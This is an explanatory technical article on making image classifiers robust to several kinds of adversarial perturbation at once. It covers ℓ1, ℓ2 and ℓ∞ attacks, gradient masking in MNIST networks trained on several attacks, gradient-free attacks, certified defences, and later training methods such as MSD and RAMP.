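# Gradient-free attacks and certified defences as alternatives to first-order adversarial training for multiple perturbation types

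## Robustness to several kinds of perturbation: the terms and the problem

An image classifier, nowadays nearly always a neural network, takes the pixel values of an image and returns one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier returns a wrong label. The usual defence, adversarial training, attacks the network while it trains and teaches it the right labels for the attacked images. This protects the network fairly well against the kind of change used in training but often does little against other kinds. For example, a network that tolerates faint noise over a whole image may still fail when a handful of pixels change a lot.

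Tramèr and Boneh (2019) found in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that the obvious remedy, training on several kinds of attack at once, can produce networks that only look robust. They named two alternatives, both computationally demanding: training on attacks that do not use gradients, and extending defences with a mathematical proof to several kinds of perturbation.

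### Perturbation sets

A classifier f should assign an image x its correct label y. An attacker adds a perturbation r, a list of changes with one for each pixel, so the classifier receives x + r. The attacker may choose r only from a perturbation set S. Small rotations and shifts can form such a set, but most research uses ℓp balls. The ℓp ball of radius ε contains every perturbation whose ℓp norm is at most ε. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single pixel, the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

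MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, illustrates the differences. Its images have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Tramèr and Boneh used radii of 10 for ℓ1, 2 for ℓ2 and 0.3 for ℓ∞.

| Perturbation set | Change per pixel if spread evenly | Pixels that can go from black to white |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 ball, radius 10 | about 0.013 | 10 |
| ℓ2 ball, radius 2 | about 0.071 | 4 |
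| ℓ∞ ball, radius 0.3 | 0.3 | none |

The ℓ∞ attacker can change the image by up to 235 units in total, more than twenty times the ℓ1 budget, but cannot turn one black pixel white. The ℓ1 attacker can completely rewrite ten pixels but can change the image as a whole only slightly. None of the three balls contains another. If one did, a defence against the larger ball would also cover the smaller one. Croce and Hein (2021) point out in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* that researchers therefore choose radii that avoid this.

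### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

During training, a loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly a network with weights θ does on image x with label y. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input tells an attacker, pixel by pixel, whether brightening or darkening that pixel would raise the loss, and how steeply. A first-order attack searches for a harmful perturbation by following this gradient. The standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which for an ℓ∞ ball repeats a single update:

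r ← clip( r + α · sign(g), −ε, ε )

Here g is the gradient at the current attacked image and α is the step size. The attack starts at a point inside the ball, moves every pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss, cuts any change larger than ε back to ε, and repeats with a new gradient. The "descent" in the name refers to the negative of the loss. For an ℓ2 ball, the step follows the gradient, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection takes the nearest point in the ball. The textbook step for ℓ1 changes only the pixel with the largest gradient. Tramèr and Boneh found this very slow and wrote a variant that changes many pixels at a time.

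Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula, a minimisation over a maximisation:

min over θ of E[ max over r ∈ S of L(θ, x + r, y) ]

E is the average over images and labels. In the inner maximum, the attacker finds the worst perturbation for a given image and the current weights. The trainer then chooses weights that minimise the average loss under these perturbations, which is the outer minimum. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images, updates the weights on the perturbed images, and then attacks the updated network again.

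Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, give the usual justification for treating the perturbation as fixed when updating the weights. This is Danskin's theorem, by which the gradient of a maximum equals the gradient of the function at the point where the maximum lies. They add that the theorem does not strictly apply, because PGD does not solve the inner problem exactly. It finds some bad perturbation, but a worse one may exist. The training loss can therefore fall either because the network has become robust or because PGD has become bad at attacking it.

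Mądry and colleagues had evidence against the second possibility. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured from this that no attacker who relies on gradients will do much better than PGD. The conjecture does not cover attackers who do not use gradients, and the experiments behind it used only ℓ∞ balls.

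### Average error and union error

For one perturbation set, the adversarial error of a classifier is the share of inputs on which some allowed perturbation produces a wrong label:

R(f; S) = E[ max over r ∈ S of 1{f(x + r) ≠ y} ]

The bracketed term 1{…} equals 1 when the label is wrong and 0 otherwise. With n sets S₁, …, Sₙ, Tramèr and Boneh define two errors:

average error = (1/n) · [ R(f; S₁) + … + R(f; Sₙ) ]

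union error = R(f; S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ)

Union error is the error rate against an attacker who picks the most damaging perturbation type separately for each image, which makes it the natural measure for security. Union accuracy is one minus the union error, or the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation in every set.

Average and union accuracy can differ widely. Croce and Hein tested a network trained only on ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy was 48.1% under ℓ∞ attack, 59.8% under ℓ2 and 7.7% under ℓ1, so its average accuracy was 38.5% but its union accuracy was 7.7%. The pattern is common. Across ten models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, *Auto-ART* (2026) reports a mean drop of 23.5 percentage points from ℓ∞ accuracy to the worst case over several norms.

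Each error has a corresponding training strategy. Under Tramèr and Boneh's "avg" strategy, the trainer attacks every image once with each perturbation type and trains on all the results. Under "max", the trainer runs the same attacks but, for each image, trains only on the result with the highest loss. On CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks, "max" reached 61.1% union accuracy. Separate networks, each trained on one type, reached 71.0% against ℓ∞ and 66.2% against ℓ1, so a single network that matched both could have reached at most 66.2% union accuracy.

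Part of such a shortfall may be unavoidable. Tramèr and Boneh prove this for an artificial task in which one strong feature usually matches the label and many weak features are each slightly correlated with it. A small ℓ∞ perturbation can shift all the weak features so that they point to the other class, and an ℓ1 perturbation can flip the strong one. An input whose strong feature points to class A and whose weak features point to class B could therefore be an A altered by the ℓ∞ attack or a B altered by the ℓ1 attack. Whichever label the classifier returns is wrong in one of the two cases. Its accuracies under the two attacks therefore add up to 100%, so no classifier can average more than 50% across them. The paper concedes that real images are far less tidy. Still, the proof means that low union accuracy in an experiment is not enough to show that training went wrong.

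### Why the cost grows with the number of types

Both strategies run one full attack per perturbation type on every training image, so the computation grows linearly with the number of types. "Max" keeps only the worst result, but this saves little because the trainer has to run every attack to find it. For MNIST, Tramèr and Boneh used 40 PGD steps for ℓ∞ and 100 each for ℓ1 and ℓ2, which makes 240 gradient computations per image in each pass over the data, against 40 for ℓ∞ alone. On CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein measured 151 seconds per pass for ℓ∞ training, 466 for "max" and 479 for "avg".

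These two strategies cause the linear growth, which is not inherent in the problem. A trainer can instead draw one norm at random for each batch, which took 161 seconds in the same comparison. After three passes of fine-tuning, this gave 41.0% union accuracy, against 42.2% for "max". *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, a 2026 study of optimisers, uses the same kind of sampling.

### Why two specialists do not make a generalist

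Tramèr and Boneh warn that combining a network that resists ℓ∞ attacks with one that resists ℓ1 attacks may produce a system that resists neither. For example, if the system averages the two outputs, an ℓ1 perturbation might leave the ℓ1-resistant network giving the right label with 60% confidence and the ℓ∞-resistant network giving a wrong one with 95%, so the average is wrong. Earlier, in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) similarly broke three defences that combined several weaker components, using attacks that took the whole combination into account.

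A cleverer design first classifies the type of attack and then sends the image to a model specialised for that type. Maini, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation type categorization for multiple adversarial perturbation robustness*, built such a pipeline, PROTECTOR, and report a gain of more than 5% over earlier adversarial training against the union of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. They argue that a perturbation made to look like another type does less damage to the specialised model that receives it. However, an attacker can also target the first stage. *TaFD* (2026) tests a similar defence against an attacker who tries to fool both stages, and finds that the first stage identifies the attack correctly less often as the attacker puts more weight on fooling it.

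*Robust CurveMoE* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) addresses this danger by admitting only specialists whose lowest accuracy across the three norms is within two points of the best candidate's, so that an image sent to the wrong specialist still has some protection. This raised union accuracy on CIFAR-100, which is harder than CIFAR-10, by 2.37 points over the strongest method in the comparison. But it works because every specialist already has some robustness to all three norms, and achieving that robustness was the original problem.

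### Empirical, true and certified accuracy

A neural network's robustness is hard to measure exactly, because deciding whether any perturbation in an ℓ∞ ball changes the label is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in general. Researchers can instead measure upper and lower bounds on robustness.

Empirical accuracy is the share of test images that survive the attacks someone has tried. A successful attack proves that the network is not robust on that image, while a failed attack proves nothing, so empirical accuracy can only be too high. Certified accuracy is the share of images for which a proof rules out every harmful perturbation in the set. Such proofs may come from pushing lower and upper bounds for every neuron through the network (interval bound propagation) or from a majority vote over noisy copies of the input (randomized smoothing, whose guarantee is probabilistic).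 A proof can fail on an image that is in fact safe, so certified accuracy can only be too low:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical accuracy

The same order holds for one ball and for a union of several.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports both accuracy under attack and certified accuracy for two networks of identical architecture on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. The first network, trained adversarially, kept 72.41% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks. Its certified accuracy was about zero, as the verifier could not prove any of the first ten images safe within its limit of 1,000 seconds. The second, trained to be certifiable, kept 68.39% accuracy under attack and had a certified accuracy of 65.08%. The second network's true robust accuracy therefore lies between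 65.08% and 68.39%, while the first's is known only to be at most 72.41%.

These figures show two gaps. The verification gap is the difference between a single model's empirical and certified accuracy, which is 3.31 points for the second network. The training gap is the difference in empirical accuracy between the best model trained on attacks and the best model trained to be certifiable, which is 4.02 points if these two networks stand in for the best of each kind. People who say that certified defences lag behind adversarial training usually compare the certified accuracy of one model with the empirical accuracy of the other, here 65.08% and 72.41%, which adds the two gaps together.

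### Four claims

The remaining terms concern the solution that Tramèr and Boneh proposed. Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients no longer point to adversarial examples that exist, so first-order attacks fail and the network looks more robust than it is. A gradient-free attack uses only the network's scores or final decisions, which masking does not hide. The effort it requires is measured in queries, where one query is one evaluation of the network on one input.

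Their argument comes down to four claims:

1. Training on first-order attacks of several types can fail through gradient masking. On MNIST, their "max" network kept only 52.4% union accuracy once gradient-free attacks joined the test.
2. Training on gradient-free attacks would avoid the masking, at a high cost.
3. Certified defences prove much less robustness than adversarial training appears to reach.
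4. Certifying more perturbation types is likely to widen that gap.

Only the first is based on experiments in their paper. The second and fourth are proposals and expectations stated in a few sentences, and the third is a judgement on the certified defences of 2019.

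## Gradient masking in models trained on several attacks

The evidence that training on first-order attacks can fail comes mainly from a small network that classifies MNIST digits. Its first layer has 32 filters, each a 5 × 5 grid of weights that slides over the image. At every position, a filter multiplies the pixels beneath it by its weights, adds up the results, adds a constant, and applies a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

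Mądry and colleagues inspected this layer after training the network on ℓ∞ attacks of radius 0.3. Only three of the 32 filters still had weights of any size, and each of these had a single one. A filter with one weight no longer compares neighbouring pixels. It only measures the brightness x of one pixel at a time:

z = ReLU( α · (x − β) )

The output z stays at zero until the pixel is brighter than the threshold β, and then rises with slope α. In one such network, Tramèr and Boneh report that two filters have a threshold of about 0.3, with slopes of 0.6 and 1.34, and the third has a threshold of about 0.7 and a slope of 0.86. The network learned these thresholds during adversarial training. When Mądry and colleagues tried to build the same features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image.

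### A worked example with one black pixel

Most MNIST pixels are either 0 or 1, and most of those are black background. For a background pixel, x = 0, the filter with slope 1.34 and threshold 0.3 outputs ReLU(1.34 × (0 − 0.3)) = ReLU(−0.402) = 0. An ℓ∞ attacker can raise the pixel to 0.3 at most, where the output is still 0, so the filter blocks any change this attacker can make to the pixel. White pixels get similar protection, because the attacker can lower them only to 0.7, where the filter's output is still positive.

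An ℓ2 attacker with radius 2 can turn the same pixel white, at a cost of a quarter of the squared budget. The output then jumps to 1.34 × 0.7 = 0.938. An ℓ1 attacker with radius 10 can do this to ten pixels. Both attackers can thus get past the filter, but a first-order attack has no way of finding out, because of the derivative of the output:

dz/dx = 0 for x < 0.3, and dz/dx = 1.34 for x > 0.3

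At x = 0 the derivative is zero, so the gradient does not show which background pixels would change the result if they crossed the threshold. The other 29 filters still pass on a small gradient, but it reflects only their small weights. If PGD spreads its ℓ2 budget evenly over the image, each pixel rises by about 0.071 and no filter switches on. More steps do not help because each one starts from the same flat region.

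Tramèr and Boneh checked this explanation by plotting the loss around two test images, along the directions that PGD and a gradient-free attack had found. The loss rose in sharp steps, and the gradient-free attack had succeeded in a direction at right angles to PGD's. Li and colleagues had suggested in 2018 that first-order attacks fail on this network because adversarial training makes its gradients very small. Tramèr and Boneh reply that small gradients would also hinder ℓ∞ attacks, yet PGD appears to work well in that norm. The thresholds explain both observations, because an ℓ∞ attack hardly ever pushes a pixel across a threshold, so the loss it encounters is smooth.

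### SLIDE, a first-order attack for ℓ1

Sparse ℓ1 Descent (SLIDE) is the attack that Tramèr and Boneh wrote to replace the slow textbook step for ℓ1. It keeps only the largest entries of the gradient and moves all of those pixels by the same amount in the direction that raises the loss:

r ← project( r + γ · e / ‖e‖₁ )

Each entry of e is the sign of that pixel's gradient (+1 or −1) if the gradient's magnitude is at or above a chosen percentile, and 0 otherwise. The step has total size γ, and the projection brings the result back into the ℓ1 ball. At the 99th percentile, each step changes about 8 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image. SLIDE also skips pixels that are already fully black or white if the step would push them past that limit.

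Later work found SLIDE to be somewhat weak. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, and SLIDE enforces this by clipping the image after the projection. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) proved that this clipping can leave part of the ℓ1 budget unused. Its attack, ℓ1-APGD, projects exactly and adapts the number of pixels it changes per step. On 11 of 12 CIFAR-10 models, accuracy was 1.4 to 11.7 points lower under ℓ1-APGD than under SLIDE. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) measured a success rate of 90.8% for SLIDE and 96.0% for ℓ1-APGD. The 2019 accuracies measured with SLIDE are therefore probably a little too high, but the differences in the MNIST experiment are far larger than that error.

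### The MNIST results

Tramèr and Boneh trained six networks and attacked each on 1,000 test images, at the radii used in the example above. PGD and SLIDE ran for 100 steps with 40 restarts. The gradient-free attacks were the Pointwise Attack for ℓ1 and the Boundary Attack for ℓ2. Both use only the network's final label to search for a misclassified image close to the original. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, under each attack.

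| Network trained on | ℓ1: SLIDE | ℓ1: Pointwise | ℓ2: PGD | ℓ2: Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 13.0 | 72.1 | 11.0 | 31.0 |
| ℓ1 attacks | 78.6 | 91.6 | 53.0 | 69.7 |
| ℓ2 attacks | 70.4 | 89.7 | 74.7 | 81.7 |
| ℓ∞ attacks | 66.9 | 15.0 | 78.1 | 14.0 |
| All three, "avg" | 66.3 | 68.6 | 77.7 | 64.6 |
| All three, "max" | 72.1 | 69.6 | 75.7 | 59.7 |

In the first three rows, the first-order attack lowers accuracy more than the gradient-free one, as expected from an attack with more information. The order reverses for the ℓ∞-trained network under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. This network seems robust to those attacks despite not being trained against them, but the gradient-free attacks remove nearly all of that robustness. Its accuracy under all ℓ2 attacks combined was 11.3%, close to the 8.5% of the network trained only on clean images. Its ℓ∞ robustness appears genuine, since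 its accuracy was 91.1% under PGD and 98.5% under a gradient-free attack.

Masking had already misled researchers about such networks. Mądry and colleagues tested theirs with ℓ2 PGD and reported quite good accuracy up to a radius of 4.5, at which the altered digits can confuse people. Maini and colleagues later trained their own ℓ∞ network and found the same pattern as Tramèr and Boneh. Its accuracy was 68.8% under ℓ2 PGD but 18.2% under the Boundary Attack, and 61.8% under ℓ1 PGD but 5.3% under the Pointwise Attack.

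The two networks trained on all three perturbation types, which matter most for the first claim, also learned the thresholds. No single first-order attack reduced the "max" network's accuracy below 70%, but the Boundary Attack alone reduced it to 59.7%. With all attacks combined, union accuracy was 49.9% for "avg" and 52.4% for "max". The networks trained separately on each type reached 91.1% against ℓ∞, 78.5% against ℓ1 and 71.8% against ℓ2, so the ceiling for a single network's union accuracy is 71.8%.

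Masking explains only part of the shortfall of about 20 points, as Tramèr and Boneh say. Accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks also fell, from 91.1% to 71.7% for "max", and there is no sign of masking in that norm. The rest of the shortfall may reflect a real conflict between the norms, or poor training.

Maini and colleagues showed that training on several attacks can easily lead to gradient masking. They trained many MNIST networks on all three norms with different settings, and nearly all kept more than 50% accuracy against gradient-based attacks alone. When they added the Pointwise Attack, only about one in ten of the "max" networks kept more than 40%.

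### Why training settles on the thresholds

A threshold at 0.3 stops the ℓ∞ attack and leaves the first-order ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks without a useful gradient, so it lowers all three training losses. The "max" strategy may make this worse, because an attack without a useful gradient achieves a low loss and would rarely be selected for training. In line with this, Maini and colleagues had to stop their "max" training after the fourth epoch, because further training favoured ℓ∞ robustness and left the network vulnerable to gradient-free attacks.

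By the same logic, a network trained only on ℓ2 attacks should also learn thresholds. Under ℓ2 PGD, the ℓ∞-trained network, which has thresholds, keeps 78.1% accuracy and the ℓ2-trained network only 74.7%, so thresholds would have helped the ℓ2-trained network against the attack it was trained on. It settled in a worse minimum of its training loss, but under all ℓ2 attacks combined it kept 71.8% accuracy, against 11.3% for the ℓ∞-trained network. Tramèr and Boneh report that the ℓ1-trained network also ended with a higher training loss than it would have had with thresholds. The test accuracies do not show this, however, since the ℓ1-trained network kept 78.6% under SLIDE and the ℓ∞-trained network 66.9%.

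Tramèr and Boneh call the result surprising and do not explain why training stops at these minima. The filters that Maini and colleagues examined suggest that the ℓ∞ attack leads training to the thresholds, since among their networks trained on a single norm, only the ℓ∞ one had filters with a single weight. If so, the ℓ1- and ℓ2-trained networks are truly robust only because of the path that training happened to take, since their training loss does not favour real robustness over masking.

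However, the number of such filters does not reliably indicate a network's robustness. Maini and colleagues found no consistent relation between this number and the amount of masking, and a network with more of these filters sometimes resisted gradient-free attacks better than one with fewer. The thresholds explain the ℓ∞-trained network's behaviour well, but in networks trained on several norms their effect also depends on the later layers.

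*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), by Tramèr, Boneh and four colleagues, had already shown that adversarial training can cause gradient masking. The training can bend the loss surface close to each image, so that attacks taking a single gradient step go the wrong way. The MNIST thresholds also defeat attacks that take many small steps, such as PGD, which might have been expected to avoid the problem.

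### CIFAR-10

Tramèr and Boneh repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, with ℓ∞ attacks of radius 4/255 and ℓ1 attacks of radius 2000/255 (about 7.8), and found no such reversal. SLIDE left the "max" network with 63.1% accuracy, and the gradient-free Pointwise Attack left it with 83.4%. All the ℓ1 attacks together left it with 62.5%, so the others added almost nothing to SLIDE. The Pointwise Attack was also weaker than SLIDE on every other CIFAR-10 network they tested.

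A likely reason is that photographs contain pixels of every brightness. Wherever a filter puts its threshold, many pixels lie close to it, and a small change can push them across. ℓ1 attacks on photographs also seldom need large changes to any one colour value. When Shirian and colleagues limited these changes to 32/255 (about 0.13) or less, ℓ1 attacks on ordinary networks typically kept 97% of their success. Adversarially trained networks varied more. On an ℓ∞-trained one, ℓ1-APGD lost more than 5% of its successes even with a limit of 64/255. But ℓ1-APGD is a first-order attack, so the gradients in that network did lead to the large changes.

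The CIFAR-10 result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Pointwise Attack is a poor attack on photographs. Croce and Hein compared it with a version of Square Attack, a gradient-free attack that tries random square-shaped changes, on 12 CIFAR-10 models at an ℓ1 radius of 12. Square Attack reduced accuracy more on every model. One model, a defence already known to mask its gradients, had 33.3% accuracy under SLIDE, 36.2% under the Pointwise Attack and 20.2% under Square Attack. Comparing only SLIDE and the Pointwise Attack would not have revealed the masking, and the Pointwise Attack was the only gradient-free attack that Tramèr and Boneh ran on CIFAR-10.

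The same comparison supports their conclusion about training on several norms, though. Three of the 12 models had been trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together, and even Square Attack lowered their accuracy less than the first-order attacks did. For example, an "avg" network from Maini and colleagues had 68.4% accuracy under Square Attack and 50.4% under ℓ1-APGD.

Masking can still occur on CIFAR-10, even when a network is trained against a single norm. Maini and colleagues trained a network only on ℓ1 attacks, and its accuracy was 69.1% under the attack used in training but 8.4% under the Pointwise Attack. Croce and Hein also saw ℓ1 training produce networks that only seemed robust. They suspect this happens because the standard ℓ1 attack always changes about the same number of pixels, so the network learns to resist only perturbations of that kind.

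Tramèr and Boneh also found that ℓ1 training on CIFAR-10 with a fixed percentile in SLIDE failed to give general robustness, so they drew the percentile at random between 80% and 99.5% for each attack. A single step then changes between about 15 and 614 of an image's 3,072 colour values. Maini and colleagues varied this number only between 5 and 20, which may be why their network failed. But they also used a larger radius, 12 instead of 7.8, so the comparison does not show that the narrower range was the cause.

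### How to recognise masking

The standard test for gradient masking is to run a first-order and a gradient-free attack at the same radius. If only the gradient-free attack succeeds, a harmful perturbation exists inside the ball, but following the gradients did not lead to it. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, list this among the symptoms of masking. Defences still fail the test, and *Keep It Real* (2025) describes one that compresses images before classifying them. It holds up well against attacks that use its gradients, but its accuracy collapses under gradient-free attacks.

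A gradient-free attack that fails does not rule out gradient masking, because the attack may just be weak, as the Pointwise Attack is on photographs. Some gradient-free attacks also fail where the loss is flat, as first-order attacks do. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) uses SPSA, which estimates the gradient by shifting the input slightly and measuring how the scores change. SPSA did less damage than PGD on all but one type of model, which the paper takes as confirmation that the others do not mask their gradients. But the shifts in that test were at most 0.001. On the MNIST network, a shift of that size would leave a black pixel far below the threshold of 0.3, and SPSA would find the same flat loss as PGD.

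Average accuracies can also hide masking. On the "avg" MNIST network, accuracy was 68.6% under the gradient-free Pointwise Attack and 66.3% under SLIDE, so the first-order attack looked stronger, as it normally is. But all ℓ1 attacks together, including a slower first-order attack that left 62.4% by itself, lowered accuracy to 53.9%, so they were evidently succeeding on different images. On the ℓ1-trained network, adding the other attacks to SLIDE lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. It is therefore safer to check, image by image, whether the gradient-free attack succeeds where every first-order attack has failed.

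Another way to check for gradient masking is to let a first-order attack change every pixel by any amount. Accuracy should then fall to 0%, because the attacker can replace the whole image. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers for marks on ballot papers, one network kept 16% accuracy under such an attack, a clear sign that the attack was failing for reasons other than robustness.

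Sometimes a first-order attack fails because of its settings, which are easy to fix. Lee and Chandrakasan found that these attacks often fail even on ordinary networks that were not designed to resist them. When a network is extremely confident, its loss is so close to zero that the computed gradient becomes useless. PGD reduced one CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 6.26%, and to 0.10% when it targeted the second most likely label instead. Another network's accuracy was 7.11% after five PGD steps and less than 0.1% after 100. These changes would not help PGD on the MNIST network, where the gradient through the threshold filters is exactly zero whichever label the attack targets.

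## Whether better gradient-based training removes the masking

After first-order adversarial training failed on MNIST, Tramèr and Boneh suggested gradient-free attacks and certified defences as alternatives. Their reasoning holds only if better first-order training would also fail. If the attacks used in training were simply too weak or badly combined, a better gradient-based method might be enough. Several groups have since tried such methods, which removed much of the gradient masking on MNIST.

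### Multi steepest descent

Maini and colleagues argue that the weakness of "avg" and "max" lies in running a separate attack for each norm, because each attack then explores only its own ball. Their method, multi steepest descent (MSD), runs a single attack that can change norm at every step:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current perturbation r.
2. From r, take one PGD step for each norm, in the direction that raises the loss fastest under that norm.
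3. Project each of the three results back into its own ball.
4. Measure the loss at all three, keep the result with the highest loss as the new r, and start again from there.

As a formula, with vₚ for the step in norm p:

rₚ ← projectₚ( r + vₚ ) for p = 1, 2 and ∞

r ← the rₚ with the highest loss

On MNIST, the ℓ∞ step was 0.01 per pixel, the ℓ2 step had length 0.1, and the ℓ1 step spread a total change of 0.8 over 5 to 20 pixels. The attack ran for 100 iterations on each image.

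"Max" training also keeps the worst of three perturbations, but compares them only once, after all three attacks finish. MSD can begin a perturbation with ℓ∞ steps and continue with ℓ1 steps from points that a pure ℓ1 attack might never reach. The result is still permitted because every iteration ends inside one of the three balls.

The three steps share one gradient, so the extra time comes mainly from evaluating the network on three candidates. Croce and Hein measured 306 seconds per pass over CIFAR-10, about twice as long as ℓ∞ training and two thirds as long as "max".

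### What MSD changed on MNIST

Maini and colleagues report a union accuracy of 58.4% for MSD, against 42.1% for their "max" network and 34.9% for "avg", at radii of 0.3 (ℓ∞), 2 (ℓ2) and 10 (ℓ1). They attacked 1,000 test images, with ten restarts for most attacks, and included the gradient-free Pointwise and Boundary Attacks. They left out attacks that estimate gradients, reasoning that the true gradients were available. That reason is weak when the true gradients may be misleading, although the same flat regions would also have affected estimates from very small shifts.

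Their ℓ1 results give a rough measure of the masking. They used three ℓ1 attacks: PGD, the Pointwise Attack and salt-and-pepper noise. The last two use no gradients, so accuracy under PGD minus accuracy under all three is the share of images on which only a gradient-free attack succeeded.

| Network trained on | Accuracy under ℓ1 PGD (%) | Accuracy under all ℓ1 attacks (%) | Only gradient-free attacks succeed (points) |
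|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ attacks | 61.8 | 4.2 | 57.6 |
| ℓ1 attacks | 74.6 | 70.0 | 4.6 |
| All three, "avg" | 66.5 | 39.2 | 27.3 |
| All three, "max" | 61.2 | 52.6 | 8.6 |
| All three, MSD | 70.4 | 65.0 | 5.4 |

By this measure, MSD has hardly more masking than the network trained on ℓ1 alone. "Max" also does fairly well, but only after Maini and colleagues stopped its training early and strengthened its ℓ1 attack. MSD was easier to train. About 40% of the settings they tried gave more than 50% union accuracy in a reduced test that included the Pointwise Attack. Changing the relative step sizes also reduced the number of threshold filters in MSD networks, but made almost no difference to "max" and "avg".

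They also compared MSD directly with the 2019 networks, and report 65.2% for MSD and 52.4% for Tramèr and Boneh's "max" network. They used fewer attacks and no restarts in this comparison, to try to match the strength of the 2019 attacks. In their own, stronger test, the same MSD network reached only the 58.4% given above.

Croce and Hein later attacked the MNIST networks of Maini and colleagues with AutoAttack, which combines several first-order attacks with the gradient-free Square Attack. Union accuracy fell from 58.4% to 48.7% for MSD, from 42.1% to 20.3% for "max" and from 34.9% to 21.1% for "avg". Nearly all of MSD's loss was in ℓ1 accuracy, which fell from 65.0% to 51.0%, while its ℓ2 and ℓ∞ accuracy changed by about one point. These figures combine the results of the first-order attacks and Square Attack, so the drop could reflect remaining masking or a weak ℓ1 attack in the earlier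 test. MSD was less robust than it had seemed, but its lead over "max" grew from 16 points to 28.

Croce and Hein also trained MNIST networks, using 50 steps of the stronger ℓ1-APGD attack for ℓ1. Drawing one of the three norms at random for each batch gave an average union accuracy of 53.9% under AutoAttack, higher than MSD's. The training schedules also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the stronger attack, but it suggests that the strength of the ℓ1 attack used in training matters at least as much as how the norms are combined.

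### Training on the two extreme norms

Maini and colleagues reported 47.0% union accuracy on CIFAR-10 for MSD, 40.6% for "avg" and 34.9% for "max", at radii of 0.03 (ℓ∞), 0.5 (ℓ2) and 12 (ℓ1). Croce and Hein measured 41.4% for the same MSD network, using stronger attacks and a slightly larger ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 (about 0.031). When they retrained all the methods under similar conditions, "max" reached 44.0% and MSD 43.9%. MSD thus helped on MNIST, where masking was the problem, but not on CIFAR-10, where Tramèr and Boneh had found no sign of masking.

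Croce and Hein's 2022 method trains only on ℓ1 and ℓ∞, the two extreme norms. It relies on the fact that a linear classifier that is safe throughout an ℓ1 ball and an ℓ∞ ball is also safe on every straight line between them, because its decision boundary is flat. With an ℓ1 radius of 12 and an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, these lines fill a region that contains an ℓ2 ball of radius about 0.6, more than the usual ℓ2 radius of 0.5. The two balls alone contain an ℓ2 ball of radius only 0.22. Croce and Hein conjecture that the rule holds approximately for neural networks. In support, they found that the ℓ2 attack hardly ever produced the highest loss during "max" training.

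The trainer runs one attack per batch and chooses the norm at random, giving more weight to the one against which the network currently does worse:

probability of norm p = errorₚ / ( error₁ + error∞ )

For example, if recent error rates were 60% under ℓ∞ attack and 40% under ℓ1 attack, the trainer would use ℓ∞ for 60% of the batches. A pass over CIFAR-10 takes 160 seconds, hardly longer than a pass with ℓ∞ alone. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* still trains on this pair of norms in 2026.

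Fine-tuning takes little enough computation that it is practical to start from a large network already trained against one norm. Croce and Hein took a WideResNet-70-16, a very large image classifier trained on ℓ∞ attacks with extra images, and fine-tuned it for three passes over the training data. Its union accuracy rose from 8.1% to 51.2% at radii of 8/255 (ℓ∞), 0.5 (ℓ2) and 12 (ℓ1), while its ℓ∞ accuracy fell by 11.3 points. Each pass took more than 10,000 seconds. On ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, a single pass of about 13.5 hours produced union accuracy of up to 26.7% at radii of 4/255 (ℓ∞), 2 (ℓ2) and 255 (ℓ1).

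The shortcut works less well on MNIST, where the same calculation predicts protection up to an ℓ2 radius of about 1.7, but the test uses 2. Training from scratch on the two extreme norms gave 50.6% union accuracy on average, below the 53.9% from sampling all three. Croce and Hein did better by fine-tuning a network trained on ℓ2 attacks for five passes at slightly enlarged radii of 0.33 and 14, reaching 57.5% in the best run. They chose this starting point to preserve ℓ2 robustness. It may also have kept the network from developing the threshold filters, since ℓ2 training does not produce them and the fine-tuning may be too short to do so.

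### RAMP and later methods

Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, address the ℓ∞ robustness that a network loses when it learns to resist ℓ1 attacks. For each batch, RAMP runs both attacks and trains on the worse result for each image, as "max" does. It then adds a second term to the loss. For images that the network still classifies correctly under the ℓ∞ attack, this term pulls its output under the ℓ1 attack towards its output under the ℓ∞ attack:

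loss = loss on the worse perturbation + λ · difference between the two outputs

RAMP also trains a copy of the network on unaltered images for one pass at a time. It compares the copy's weight changes with those from adversarial training, layer by layer, and emphasises the part that points in the same direction. This is meant to preserve accuracy on ordinary images, and takes only about 6 seconds per pass for a small network.

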